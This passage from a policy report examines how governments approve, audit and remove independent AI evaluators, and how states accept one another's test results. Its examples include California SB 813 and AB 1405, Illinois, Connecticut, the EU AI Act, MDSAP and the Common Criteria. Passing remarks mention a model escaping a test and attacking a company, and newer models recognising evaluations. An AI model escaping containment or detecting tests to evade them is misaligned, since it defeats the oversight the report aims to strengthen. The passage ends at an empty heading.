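The courts were slow and did not agree. The Court of Justice held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021, 11 years after the fraud was exposed. EU law now requires notified bodies to make surprise visits to medical device makers at least once every five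 years.

An AI evaluator that tests only the model version a developer provides, on a date agreed in advance, is in much the same position as TÜV Rheinland was. Its overseer should ask how often the evaluator has checked that hospitals are using the version it tested.

### The verifiers that came back within months

In the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, the overseer did act. Under the Kyoto Protocol, projects that cut emissions in developing countries earned credits that industrialised countries could count towards their own targets. Project developers hired and paid private verifiers to check whether the projects qualified and whether the cuts were real. An Executive Board elected by the participating states accredited the verifiers.

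In November 2008 the Board suspended the Norwegian company DNV, then the largest verifier, after a spot check at DNV's offices. The problems concerned its internal reviews and whether it had assigned qualified staff. In September 2009 the Board suspended the British arm of SGS, which could not show that its staff had vetted projects properly. In March 2010 it suspended Germany's TÜV SÜD, which had endorsed projects despite its own doubts about them. All three were working again within months.

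The Board deserves credit for gathering its own evidence and for suspending market leaders without waiting for a scandal over worthless credits. The suspensions were also short enough for the verifiers to fix their procedures and stay in business.

But better procedures did not make the credits reliable. In a 2016 study for the European Commission, the German research group Öko-Institut estimated that 85% of the projects it covered were unlikely to have produced real, additional emissions cuts of the size claimed. Much of the fault lay in the rules for deciding whether a project would have gone ahead anyway, so a verifier could follow them and still approve a bad project. The Board approved the methods, accredited the verifiers and issued the credits, so it was badly placed to conclude that its own rules were the problem.

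### Four principles for separating roles

Kalkar and colleagues want to prevent one institution from holding so many roles in AI. They propose four principles:

- Findings are evidence, not verdicts, so someone other than the evaluator decides what follows from them.
- Those who set rules do not apply them. Lawmakers decide which uses need an evaluation and standards bodies decide what a good one involves, but neither carries it out.
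- Those who apply rules do not police themselves. A separate body approves evaluators, reviews their work and punishes failures.
- Those who pay do not control the evaluation, which is the purpose of the pooled fund.

The approving body would review a random sample of evaluations, along with those with the most serious consequences and those that drew credible complaints. It would accept each one, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. An evaluator that drew unsupported conclusions would have to redo the analysis or run more tests at its own expense. After serious or repeated failures, the evaluator would get no new assignments while the body reconsidered its approval.

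Kalkar and colleagues cite the PCAOB as a model for these reviews, but their scheme separates writing standards from enforcing them, whereas the PCAOB does both. This separation should make it easier for inspectors to report that a standard is bad, which nobody on the Clean Development Mechanism's Board had much reason to do. But with so many bodies involved, each can assume that another has checked, as happened with PIP. Someone should therefore be explicitly responsible for passing complaints and incident reports between them.

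### Who checks the last checker?

Kalkar and colleagues say who should approve the fund administrator's budget, but not who could dismiss the leaders of the approving body. Adding another overseer above it would only raise the same question about the new one. In practice the chain of oversight usually ends with a legislature or minister, who answers to voters but rarely knows much about AI testing. Placing several imperfect checks of different kinds on the approving body is more promising, because they are unlikely to fail together.

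Similar bodies in other countries could inspect each other's files. This peer review would bring in expertise, but reviewers who expect to be reviewed in turn have reason to be lenient. Before the PCAOB existed, the big American accounting firms reviewed one another, and Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen a clean report the winter Enron collapsed.

Courts are more independent and can compel evidence, but they act only when somebody sues, and they are better at deciding whether an overseer exceeded its powers than whether its inspectors are competent. For example, a small Nevada accounting firm that the PCAOB had criticised and begun to investigate helped bring the 2010 case against the PCAOB. The judges changed who could remove the PCAOB's members and did not have to decide whether the criticism was fair.

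If the approving body publishes each decision with its reasons, people outside the system can notice patterns. A rival evaluator, for example, can point out that the body forgives large firms for the same faults that lose small firms their approval. This works only if the people who notice have somewhere to complain.

An outside examiner could also test the approving body's own inspectors by adding a few deliberately flawed evaluation files to the ones they review and counting how many they catch. The examiner would need to keep secret which files were planted, but wouldn't need authority over anyone. A legislature could understand the score without knowing how to test a model.

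### Removing an operator that nobody can replace

All of this assumes the overseer can do without the operator, which is often untrue. Suppose five evaluators are approved to assess biological risks, and each is busy 90% of the time. If the overseer removes one, the other four have enough spare time to take on about 44% of its work, and the rest must wait. If there were only two, the remaining one could take on about 11%. Developers would then ask the government to waive the evaluations or bring the evaluator back, and both requests would be hard to refuse.

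Something like this happened in Europe after the PIP breast implant scandal. The EU made the requirements for notified bodies much stricter, and fewer of them remained to certify medical devices. In 2023 it had to postpone its deadlines for recertifying older devices by several years, partly because the notified bodies could not finish the work in time and hospitals might have run short of devices.

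An authority that can't do without an evaluator can still withdraw approval for one kind of work, bar the individuals responsible, or let the evaluator finish its current jobs under supervision but take no new ones. If the law only lets the authority withdraw approval altogether, the authority may do nothing. With a non-profit, the authority could also require new leadership as a condition of approval, which keeps the testers and their knowledge in place.

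These measures are easier if the authority prepares for them when it appoints the operator. The contract can require the evaluator to store its plans, test files and results in a form that a successor can use, much as companies can move their identifier codes. It can also bar the evaluator from enforcing terms that keep its staff from joining the successor. The authority can pay a second evaluator to do a small share of the work every year, even if the first is cheaper and better, so that another organization already knows the developer's systems.

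## How do laws now select and approve AI evaluators?

An authority can withdraw an evaluator's approval only if a law requires approval, and so far few laws do. Four US states passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026. California and Connecticut will approve some evaluators, Illinois will require audits but let developers pick the auditor, and Virginia has ordered a study. Congress has passed no such law. The EU has a detailed approval system for some AI products but lets frontier developers appoint their own outside evaluators.

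| Rule | Who approves the evaluator | Is an audit compulsory? | What the audit is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | A court can consider it as evidence |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register | No | Depends on the law it checks compliance with |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection | No | "Evidentiary support" in civil cases |
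| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody | Yes, every year from 2028 | It meets a legal duty |
| EU AI Act, notified bodies | A national authority | For some high-risk systems | Access to the EU market |
| EU code of practice | Nobody | For signatories, with exceptions | Helps to show compliance with the AI Act |

### How California reduced the value of a certificate

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how much legislators changed their position on what effect an evaluator's approval should have.

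In 2025 the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for the attorney general to designate private organisations for three years at a time. These organisations would certify AI models and applications, and a certificate would protect against claims for injury or property damage. If a certified model had filed a patient's urgent referral as routine and she had lost her sight, she could not have won damages from the developer or the hospital unless there was intentional misconduct.

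A Senate committee's analysis called this "near total immunity". It warned that developers would have little economic reason to keep looking for dangers once they had a certificate, and that companies using the model would have a reason not to look at all. It also predicted that certifiers would lower their standards as they competed for clients.

McNerney then agreed to a weaker version, in which a court would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but the patient could rebut this with evidence. Anyone who sues for negligence already has to prove carelessness, so the presumption might not have changed many verdicts. It would probably have mattered most in expensive or uncertain cases, where a lawyer could have decided not to sue because of it.

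The final law creates no presumption. An audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit, so the court can weigh it with the other evidence.

This protects patients better but gives developers less reason to hire an evaluator. Suppose a developer expects to pay $10 million a year in claims, and an audit costs $2 million. A certificate that blocked nine-tenths of claims would save $9 million, so the developer would want to buy it and might look for a lenient certifier. An audit that reduced claims by only a tenth would save $1 million, so the developer probably wouldn't buy one unless customers or insurers asked for it.

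A coalition of consumer and children's groups doubted that any organisation in the US could qualify under the early draft, except perhaps Fathom, the bill's sponsor. The coalition also read the draft as requiring the attorney general to designate at least one organisation, even if no applicant was good enough. The final law does not set a minimum number of designations.

### What an applicant in California must show

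Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs. An applicant must have staff with enough technical expertise and submit its qualifications, its proposed methods and benchmarks, and documents that let the agency check its claims. The law does not require a practical test, such as finding planted flaws in a model, but the agency could add one because it writes the detailed criteria.

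The test of independence allows an IVO to accept money from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. The IVO must also have "no operational or management dependence" on that company. This requirement could be hard to apply, because an evaluator such as METR cannot examine an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access. If the agency counts that as operational dependence, hardly any evaluator of frontier models will qualify, but if it doesn't, the test will not cover the dependence that evaluators complain about. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

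The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These procedures must take into account conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records, failure to follow standards, cybersecurity lapses, and any conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. A test in which a model escaped and attacked a real company could probably count as a cybersecurity lapse. The law lets the agency decide how quickly the procedures operate.

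Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on any changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. It may redact trade secrets and security information, but must describe what it removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This reporting rule is useful, but the report covers the IVO's general practice and need not include any audit's findings.

An earlier version of SB 813, still current in June 2026, would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of standard, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains. The lower level would have covered compliance with state law, and the higher one systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to judge those systems. The commission would have had one seat each for academia, civil society and workers, two for AI businesses,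 and two for state officials.

The final law has no commission. The agency looks for suitable standards that others have written, and it consults the public through working groups. The working groups must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency can also consult consumer and labour groups, but only "as appropriate".

### A register of auditors

The companion law, AB 1405, covers a wider group of auditors but requires less of them at the start. From 1 January 2029, anyone who offers, sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" must first register with the Government Operations Agency, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Research into what AI agents can do would probably fall outside this definition, so a group like METR could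 continue much of its work without registering.

To register, an auditor gives the agency its contact details, any certificates it holds, a description of up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. It must explain the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, but the agency does not have to assess whether the explanation is sound. The register must carry a notice that the state does not endorse the auditors on it. But auditors must display their registration numbers on all their advertising, and customers could easily mistake the number for state approval.

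The rules are stricter once an audit begins. An auditor may not have a financial or business relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Accenture might well fail that test because of its joint business group with Anthropic. An auditor also may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility for the subject of the audit as an employee of the client. It must list any gaps in the evidence or access it received, and keep its records for ten years.

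Earlier versions of the law barred an auditor from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law only stops individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit. A tester who hopes to join the developer could therefore write a lenient report and apply once the audit ends, much like the credit analysts who favoured their future employers.

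California also requires the auditor to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix each deficiency, which the ISO/IEC standard for certifiers forbids. California's ban on self-review covers systems that the auditor materially designed or built, so an auditor who only described a repair could probably still check it the following year.

The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its rules on independence, competence and the content of reports if they follow their own profession's standards. Those standards are strict about independence, but they were not written to establish whether someone can test an AI model. When the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it refers the case to the California Board of Accountancy for investigation. The agency can remove other auditors from the register itself, after giving them written notice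 and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

### What the governor's report would add

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that the two laws were a first step towards a more complex system with more required audits. In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up both laws and convened four experts to advise on stronger ones. The experts are Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson, Rob Reich and Jason Goldman (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

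The Government Operations Agency published its report in November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026), one of its concerns was that audits should assess risks accurately and not become regulatory theatre. The report's main recommendations were that the state set baseline standards itself and make independent testing compulsory during training, development and deployment. Both would reverse choices in the law that Newsom had signed ten weeks before the report came out.

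Evaluators would need a licence, which the state could revoke if they lost their independence or technical expertise. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that licensed IVOs would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order an immediate shutdown on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and a court would review the order later. An evaluator's report could then lead to a shutdown within hours, so a careless evaluator would do much more damage than under SB 813.

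The report also recommends that California consider having officials assign evaluations instead of letting developers hire their own auditors. This would differ from Hadfield and Clark's scheme, in which developers choose among licensed regulators, and would remove much of the pressure that Saurous described. The report leaves the decision to whoever drafts the bill.

A less promising idea is to add a surcharge to the fees that AI companies pay auditors and spend the money on CalCompute, a planned public computing service. A 10% surcharge would add $200,000 to the cost of a $2 million audit, so developers that ordered more thorough audits would pay more towards CalCompute. A charge based on revenue or computing power would raise the money without discouraging thorough audits.

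The recommendations are not binding. Legislators can propose bills starting 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Illinois and Connecticut made opposite choices

Illinois's SB 315 requires some AI developers to hire independent auditors, but the state does not approve the auditors in advance. The law's strictest rules apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the law firm Cooley, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify. The auditor needs appropriate expertise, must avoid specified conflicts of interest, and must follow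 generally accepted auditing standards. But Kalkar and colleagues found that the law does not name an authority to decide who meets these conditions. In practice, the developer will decide whether an auditor qualifies, and the state can object only afterwards.

The audit checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law. The law requires the developer to publish and follow a safety framework, in which it defines its own thresholds for catastrophic risk. An honest auditor could therefore report that a company fully complied even if its thresholds were far too lax.

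Illinois requires more publication than California. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of it, and send the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. After a few years, officials could compare how different auditors treated similar problems, which would give them better evidence for approving auditors than any they have now.

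Connecticut provides for approved evaluators but does not require audits. A May 2026 law created a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can choose up to five expert-led IVOs to assess AI systems against risk standards set by the state. This focus on systems would suit a hospital group better than Illinois' approach, since an IVO could examine how staff actually use the referral-sorting model. A company that passes can use the result as "evidentiary support" in civil cases, which gives companies some reason to volunteer.

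California's agency can designate every candidate that meets its criteria, but Connecticut's limit of five means officials may also have to rank good candidates and reject some. Choosing the five highest scorers might produce five similar organisations that miss the same faults. Connecticut would learn more from the pilot if the five used different methods and at least two of them assessed the same system.

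Virginia's law of April 2026 only calls for the state's Technology and Science Commission to study whether IVOs would be feasible and useful. An Ohio bill from December 2025 would let the attorney general license IVOs that are independent of the industry and have rigorous methods. The IVOs could choose which risks to assess. The bill would also let the state revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete. This is a good idea that is missing from SB 813's list, because an evaluator could keep perfect records and avoid every conflict of interest while using a test that the newest models recognise.

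For now, New York avoids having to approve evaluators by having a state centre do the testing. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that Binghamton University will host the work and more than 80 scientists will contribute. But the centre can only study what companies disclose publicly, so it will not see models before their release. It is more independent than many private evaluators, but it lacks the access that developers give them.

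### The proposals in Congress

The federal plans have changed several times since June, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. That draft would have had CAISI license most IVOs. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that they split the draft into 11 bills and put the rules on catastrophic risk into a separate FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. Under that act, a new under secretary of commerce for AI security would license the evaluators, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The largest developers would undergo an assessment every six months.

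*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three serious bills that existed by 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic circulated privately in Congress.

| Proposal | Who would evaluate | The government's role | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
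| Revised FRONTIER Act | IVOs | Could block models, but would set no binding safety standards | Trahan's bill, without Obernolte's formal support |
| MONITOR Act | IVOs | Would have to approve an advanced model before release | Senator Adam Schiff's bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff inside the companies | Would set safety standards and could block a release | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
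| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators without a licence | Could ask a court to block a model | Leaked in October |

The choice of evaluator matters most under the MONITOR Act. If a developer cannot release a model without approval, and the regulator relies on an IVO's findings, a lenient IVO could be worth billions of dollars to the developer. The regulator would therefore need to assign the IVOs itself or recheck a good share of their work. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model could reach the market without approval, so a lenient report would be worth less to the developer.

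The SAFE AI Act would have public employees test models, both before the developer used them internally and before release. These employees would not need to win the developer's next contract. This arrangement is much closer to the US practice of stationing inspectors at nuclear plants than anything developers have offered so far. The Act's weakness is that most of its measures would not start until 18 months after it became law, by which time a leading developer might have released nine more models.

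Anthropic's draft is the most permissive about who may evaluate AI models. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Kalkar and colleagues add that the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

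Lawmakers could reasonably decide not to license evaluators. A new regulator may not know how to judge them, and slow licensing could keep out small groups that find serious faults. The policy framework Anthropic published in June relies on publicity instead. An evaluator with no financial interest in the developer would read the company's unredacted risk report. It would then say in a published review whether the redactions were justified and where it disagreed with the report. A weak review could damage the evaluator's reputation.

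But few readers could tell whether a review was weak, and the state would have no licence to revoke. The developer would decide who was qualified, at least until somebody challenged the choice. If the state licensed evaluators of catastrophic risks and let others publish without a licence, it would keep most of the advantages of Anthropic's approach.

None of the proposals is close to becoming law. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced. For now, the only federal arrangement for outside audits is the voluntary White House accord. CNA reported that each signatory will "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

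### The EU's two routes

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the system of notified bodies that Europe already had for products such as medical devices. An organisation that wants to assess high-risk AI applies to an authority in its own country, usually with a certificate from the national accreditor. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the organisation is accredited, or two months if it relies on other evidence.

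The independence rules for notified bodies are stricter than California's. A notified body must be independent of the company it assesses, that company's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its senior managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and the body may not do consulting that could compromise its judgment. It must also have liability insurance, unless the state accepts the liability, and enough in-house expertise to check its subcontractors' work.

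The Act also bars the authorities from offering the services that notified bodies sell, and it requires the officials who decide on an application to be different from those who assessed it. These restrictions resemble Kalkar and colleagues' rule that a body that approves evaluators should not do evaluations itself.

However, the company still chooses and pays its notified body, and most companies will not need one. Developers of most kinds of high-risk AI on the Act's main list, such as systems for screening job applicants, can assess their own systems. Systems that identify people from their faces or other physical features need a notified body if no recognised European standards exist or the developer has not fully applied them. AI in a product that already needs outside assessment, such as many medical devices, goes through the procedure for that product. If a company sold the referral-sorting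 model in Europe for that purpose, the model would probably count as medical software and need a notified body.

The rules on designating notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the duties that would bring those bodies customers. Under the agreement, the main duties for systems on the Act's list move from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products move from August 2027 to August 2028. The delay gives authorities time to find competent bodies, which Europe badly lacked when it tightened its rules on medical devices. But a body that invests in AI assessors now may wait a year or more for much of the work.

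The EU has planned better than the American states for removing a notified body. The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw a designation, and the Commission can step in if the authority fails to act. That could have helped in the breast implant scandal, when the German certifier kept its designation. After a withdrawal, properly issued certificates can remain valid for nine months if the authorities confirm that the systems are safe and another notified body takes responsibility for them. Hospitals would not have to switch off a safe AI system because its certifier had failed.

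The rules for frontier models are different. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require outside evaluators. The rules on outside evaluators are in a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluators.

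Under the code, signatories appoint independent external evaluators in addition to doing their own tests. An evaluator is adequately qualified if it knows the kind of risk in question, has skill and experience in testing models, has suitable information security, and agrees to protect confidential information. The developer first judges whether an evaluator meets these conditions, and no authority has to approve the evaluator before it starts work.

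A developer does not need an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when it makes a reasonable effort to find a qualified evaluator and fails, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Some exception is probably necessary because there are so few evaluators in the world. But a developer could also fail to find one because it offered little access or a very short deadline, so the Commission should ask to see the terms of the call.

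The Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. This is the only part of the EU's system for frontier models in which a public authority chooses the evaluator, and it applies even to developers that do not sign the code.

### Which of the six criteria the laws test

The laws and the code examine some of the qualities that matter in an evaluator closely and others hardly at all.

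| Criterion | California | Illinois | EU notified bodies | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | IVOs submit qualifications and methods; other auditors describe theirs | Expertise required, but nobody checks it first | An authority assesses it | The developer judges it |
| Standing | No minimum record | No minimum record | Must be a legal entity with insurance or state cover | Experience in testing models |
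| Independence | Detailed rules, but the client can pay | Rules on specified conflicts | The strictest rules, but the client pays | Must be independent, but the developer appoints |
| Accountability | The agency can end a designation or registration | No approval to withdraw | Suspension or withdrawal, and appeals against decisions | No approval to withdraw |
| Community backing | Groups can comment on the criteria for IVOs | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
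| Governmental recognition | Approval provides it | The audit meets a state duty | Approval provides it across the EU | Depends on the Commission accepting the work |

These laws focus most on independence, probably because legislators can write rules about shares, jobs and fees without knowing how to test a model. Competence is harder to write into a statute, and none of these laws requires an evaluator to show competence by finding flaws that an examiner has planted. An accreditor might ask for proficiency tests, but somebody would first have to create them for AI. California's agency has until 2028 to publish its criteria, which is enough time to try such a test on a few volunteers.

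The laws sensibly put little weight on an evaluator's standing. Requiring five years of experience would exclude most AI evaluators and favour large consultancies whose experience is in other fields.

The laws require almost no evidence of community backing. California lets interested groups comment on the criteria, but no candidate has to show that hospitals, patients or anyone else would rely on its work. This is defensible where a state can approve many evaluators and users can choose among them. It is less defensible in Connecticut, where five organisations will share the whole pilot, or in any state that starts to assign evaluators to developers. People affected by the choice should at least be able to comment on the candidates before officials decide.

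Governmental recognition differs from the other criteria because a government recognises an evaluator by approving it. But the approval applies only within that government's jurisdiction. An IVO that California designates in 2028 will still have to persuade Illinois, the EU and other governments to recognise it.

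## How does one state come to accept another state's evaluator?

Suppose an evaluator approved by Singapore tests the referral-sorting model, and the developer then wants to sell the model to French hospitals. The French regulator could repeat the whole evaluation, but the developer would pay twice and the work would tie up scarce testers. The regulator could instead accept some of the Singaporean evaluator's work, but deciding how much is difficult.

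### Four things a state can accept

At a minimum, France can accept that the evaluator is competent, meaning that its staff know how to test this kind of model. France can also accept the test data, for instance that the model filed 30 of 2,000 urgent letters as routine. It can accept the conclusion that the model is safe enough for hospitals. Or it can give the evaluator's certificate legal effect, so that French hospitals may use the model without any further French decision.

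A state can stop at any of these points. France may respect the evaluator but reject its data because all the letters were in English. It may accept the data, which show that the model misfiled 1.5% of urgent letters, but allow only 1% where Singapore allows 2%. Even two states with the same 2% limit can reach different conclusions, because the 95% interval around 1.5% runs from about 1.0% to 2.1%. A regulator that goes by the best estimate would pass the model, but one that requires the whole interval to be below the limit would not. A French official who agrees that the model is safe may still have no power to accept a Singaporean certificate in place of the one EU law requires.

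| What a state accepts | Where states already do this | What it still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Accreditors' recognition arrangement | Whether to rely on a particular result |
| Test data | Safety tests on chemicals | Whether the chemical is safe enough |
| Conclusion | Security certificates for IT products, up to a set level | Whether to buy or require the product |
| Legal effect | EU trade agreements on listed products | Little, unless it challenges the certifier |

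States can benefit from accepting one another's test data while still making their own decisions, as they do with chemicals. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have had to accept one another's chemical safety tests if the laboratory followed agreed methods and rules of good practice. A company can therefore test a pesticide once and send the results to every member government, and each government decides whether farmers may use it. The OECD estimates that this saves more than €300 million a year. AI has very few such agreed methods, which is probably the main reason a regulator can't yet accept a foreign institute's data without checking it.

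A state can accept foreign evaluations before it has the expertise to do its own. A country without testers may give legal effect to foreign certificates precisely because it can't check them. Britain has the expertise, but it still accepts the EU's CE mark on many products, including products that EU notified bodies assessed, although the EU doesn't accept assessments by British bodies in return. One-sided acceptance makes sense for a smaller market, because a developer might not bother to sell in a country that insists on its own evaluation.

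### Accreditors that inspect one another

If Singapore's accreditor vouches for the evaluator, France still needs a reason to trust the accreditor. For about 25 years, accreditors have dealt with this by reviewing one another. ILAC used to run the reviews for laboratories, and the IAF ran them for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) replaced both on 1 January 2026 and launched its own Multilateral Recognition Arrangement. The American accreditor ANAB's notice *Global Accreditation Cooperation* gives the new organisation's short name as Global ACI. According to ENAC, the Spanish accreditor, ILAC and the IAF decided to merge in 2019, and the new organisation admitted its first 156 accreditation bodies in 2025. Many laws and contracts still use the old names, so a selector who finds "ILAC" in one should check the accreditor's status with Global ACI.

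An accreditor normally applies for recognition through a regional group. APAC's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated replaces IAF and ILAC* describes APAC, which covers Asia and the Pacific, as the largest of these groups. Assessors from accreditors in other countries visit the applicant, read its files and watch its staff assess a laboratory or certifier to check whether it meets ISO/IEC 17011, an international standard for accreditors. If the group's members are satisfied, they admit the applicant for specific kinds of work, such as testing or the certification of management systems. The other members then treat its accreditations in those fields as equivalent to their own and repeat the review every few years.

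With peer review, those 156 accreditors don't have to negotiate 12,090 separate agreements, one for each pair. Each accreditor needs only one review per cycle.

The Global Accreditation Cooperation arrangement binds accreditors, but a government can ignore an accredited result unless its own law requires acceptance. *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated*, from Britain's national accreditor, UKAS, overstates what governments do when it gives the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Within Europe, however, EU law requires national authorities to accept the accreditations of any European accreditor that has passed its peer review.

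The arrangement also relies on three judgments in a row. The peer reviewers must be right about the accreditor, the accreditor about the evaluator, and the evaluator about the model. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. Accreditors may also go easy on one another, as the big American accounting firms did.

France could rely less on this chain if evaluators from several countries took the same practical test. The OPCW tests chemical laboratories this way, so it can use laboratories in 24 countries without asking its members to trust one another's accreditors. An examiner could send the same models with planted flaws to evaluators in Singapore, France and Kenya, and each government could look at the scores.

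### One audit and five decisions

Medical device makers used to receive separate inspections from every country where they sold. Since 2017 the regulators of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States have shared a single audit through the Medical Device Single Audit Program.

The regulators first assess private auditing companies together, by visiting their offices and watching them at work. A company that passes can audit manufacturers. It checks a manufacturer's quality system against an international standard and the extra rules of whichever of the five countries the manufacturer sells in. It grades each fault, with 5 the most serious, and the regulators receive its report. If it finds a grade 5 fault, more than two grade 4 faults, a threat to public health or any fraud, it must warn the regulators within five working days.

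Each regulator then makes its own decision, and none has to admit a device because another did. Canada requires a certificate from the program for all but the lowest-risk devices. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts the report in place of its routine inspections but can still send its own inspectors when it suspects a problem. The other three use the report as evidence in their own procedures.

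This may be the best model for AI in the near term, because the states share the expense of the auditor's time inside the company and give up very little control. A few governments could jointly approve one evaluator to work inside a frontier developer, and each could add its own questions. Canada and Japan, for example, might ask for tests in French and Japanese. The rule on urgent warnings is also worth copying, perhaps with a deadline shorter than five working days, since an AI agent can do a lot of damage in that time.

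But the program's auditors check how a manufacturer runs its factory and handles complaints, not whether its pacemakers work. The manufacturer also chooses and pays its auditor. A lenient auditor will mislead all five governments that use the report, so a shared AI audit needs stronger safeguards for how auditors are assigned and how their work is rechecked than five separate audits would.

### Accepting certificates up to a limit

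The Common Criteria are an international method for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. They define seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, from EAL1 to EAL7. A higher level means that the evaluator examined the product more thoroughly, not necessarily that the product is more secure. The evaluator mainly checks at EAL1 that the product does what its documents describe, while at EAL7 the developer must support the design with formal mathematical proofs.

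About 30 countries belong to the recognition arrangement. In a country that issues certificates, a laboratory evaluates the product, and a national body checks the laboratory's work before signing the certificate. Experts from other members periodically follow one of the country's evaluations to see whether the work is good enough. Some members issue no certificates and only accept those of others, an option many countries might want for AI.

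Until 2014, members recognised one another's certificates up to EAL4. They then lowered the general limit to EAL2 and kept EAL4 only for products evaluated against a detailed specification that members developed together. A member can also refuse a certificate where its own law or national security requires it.

States with 15 years' experience of the arrangement decided to accept less because certificates from different countries were hard to compare. Without a shared specification, the evaluator has to decide what to test and how thoroughly, and two competent laboratories can decide differently. A joint specification settles much of this beforehand. Some European countries accepted much higher levels from one another for smart cards, where their laboratories used common attack methods and regularly compared notes.

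For AI, this suggests that two governments would gain more from writing one good test together than from declaring general confidence in each other's institutes. They could begin with a narrow question, such as whether a model can find and exploit flaws in a standard set of software, and accept each other's findings on that question alone.

### How a foreign evaluator could work under EU law

The EU's AI Act allows the fullest kind of acceptance. Under Article 39, an organisation outside the EU can do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the organisation meets the requirements for notified bodies or ensures an equivalent level of compliance. An AI system with that organisation's certificate could then be sold in the EU.

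The EU has made such agreements for other products. Typically, an authority in the partner country chooses and supervises the certifiers there, and the certifiers test products against the EU's rules. So if the EU and Singapore made an agreement covering hospital AI, the Singaporean evaluator would apply the European limit on misfiled letters. Such an agreement is easier to reach because neither side has to change its rules. But the evaluator has to learn a second set of rules, and the EU has to trust a foreign authority to notice when the evaluator misapplies them.

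The EU's agreements with Australia, Japan and the US are all more than 20 years old and cover listed products, so they would need new chapters for AI. A chapter with the US would be awkward because California can't make a trade agreement of its own. The evaluators it approves would depend on the federal government for recognition in Europe, and there is no federal law for approving evaluators. But a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, already chooses the American bodies that may assess radio equipment for Europe.

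METR can still evaluate a frontier model under the EU's code of practice, which lets the developer choose the evaluator. An American evaluator may therefore find it easier to evaluate the most dangerous models than to certify a face-recognition system.

### What the international network does

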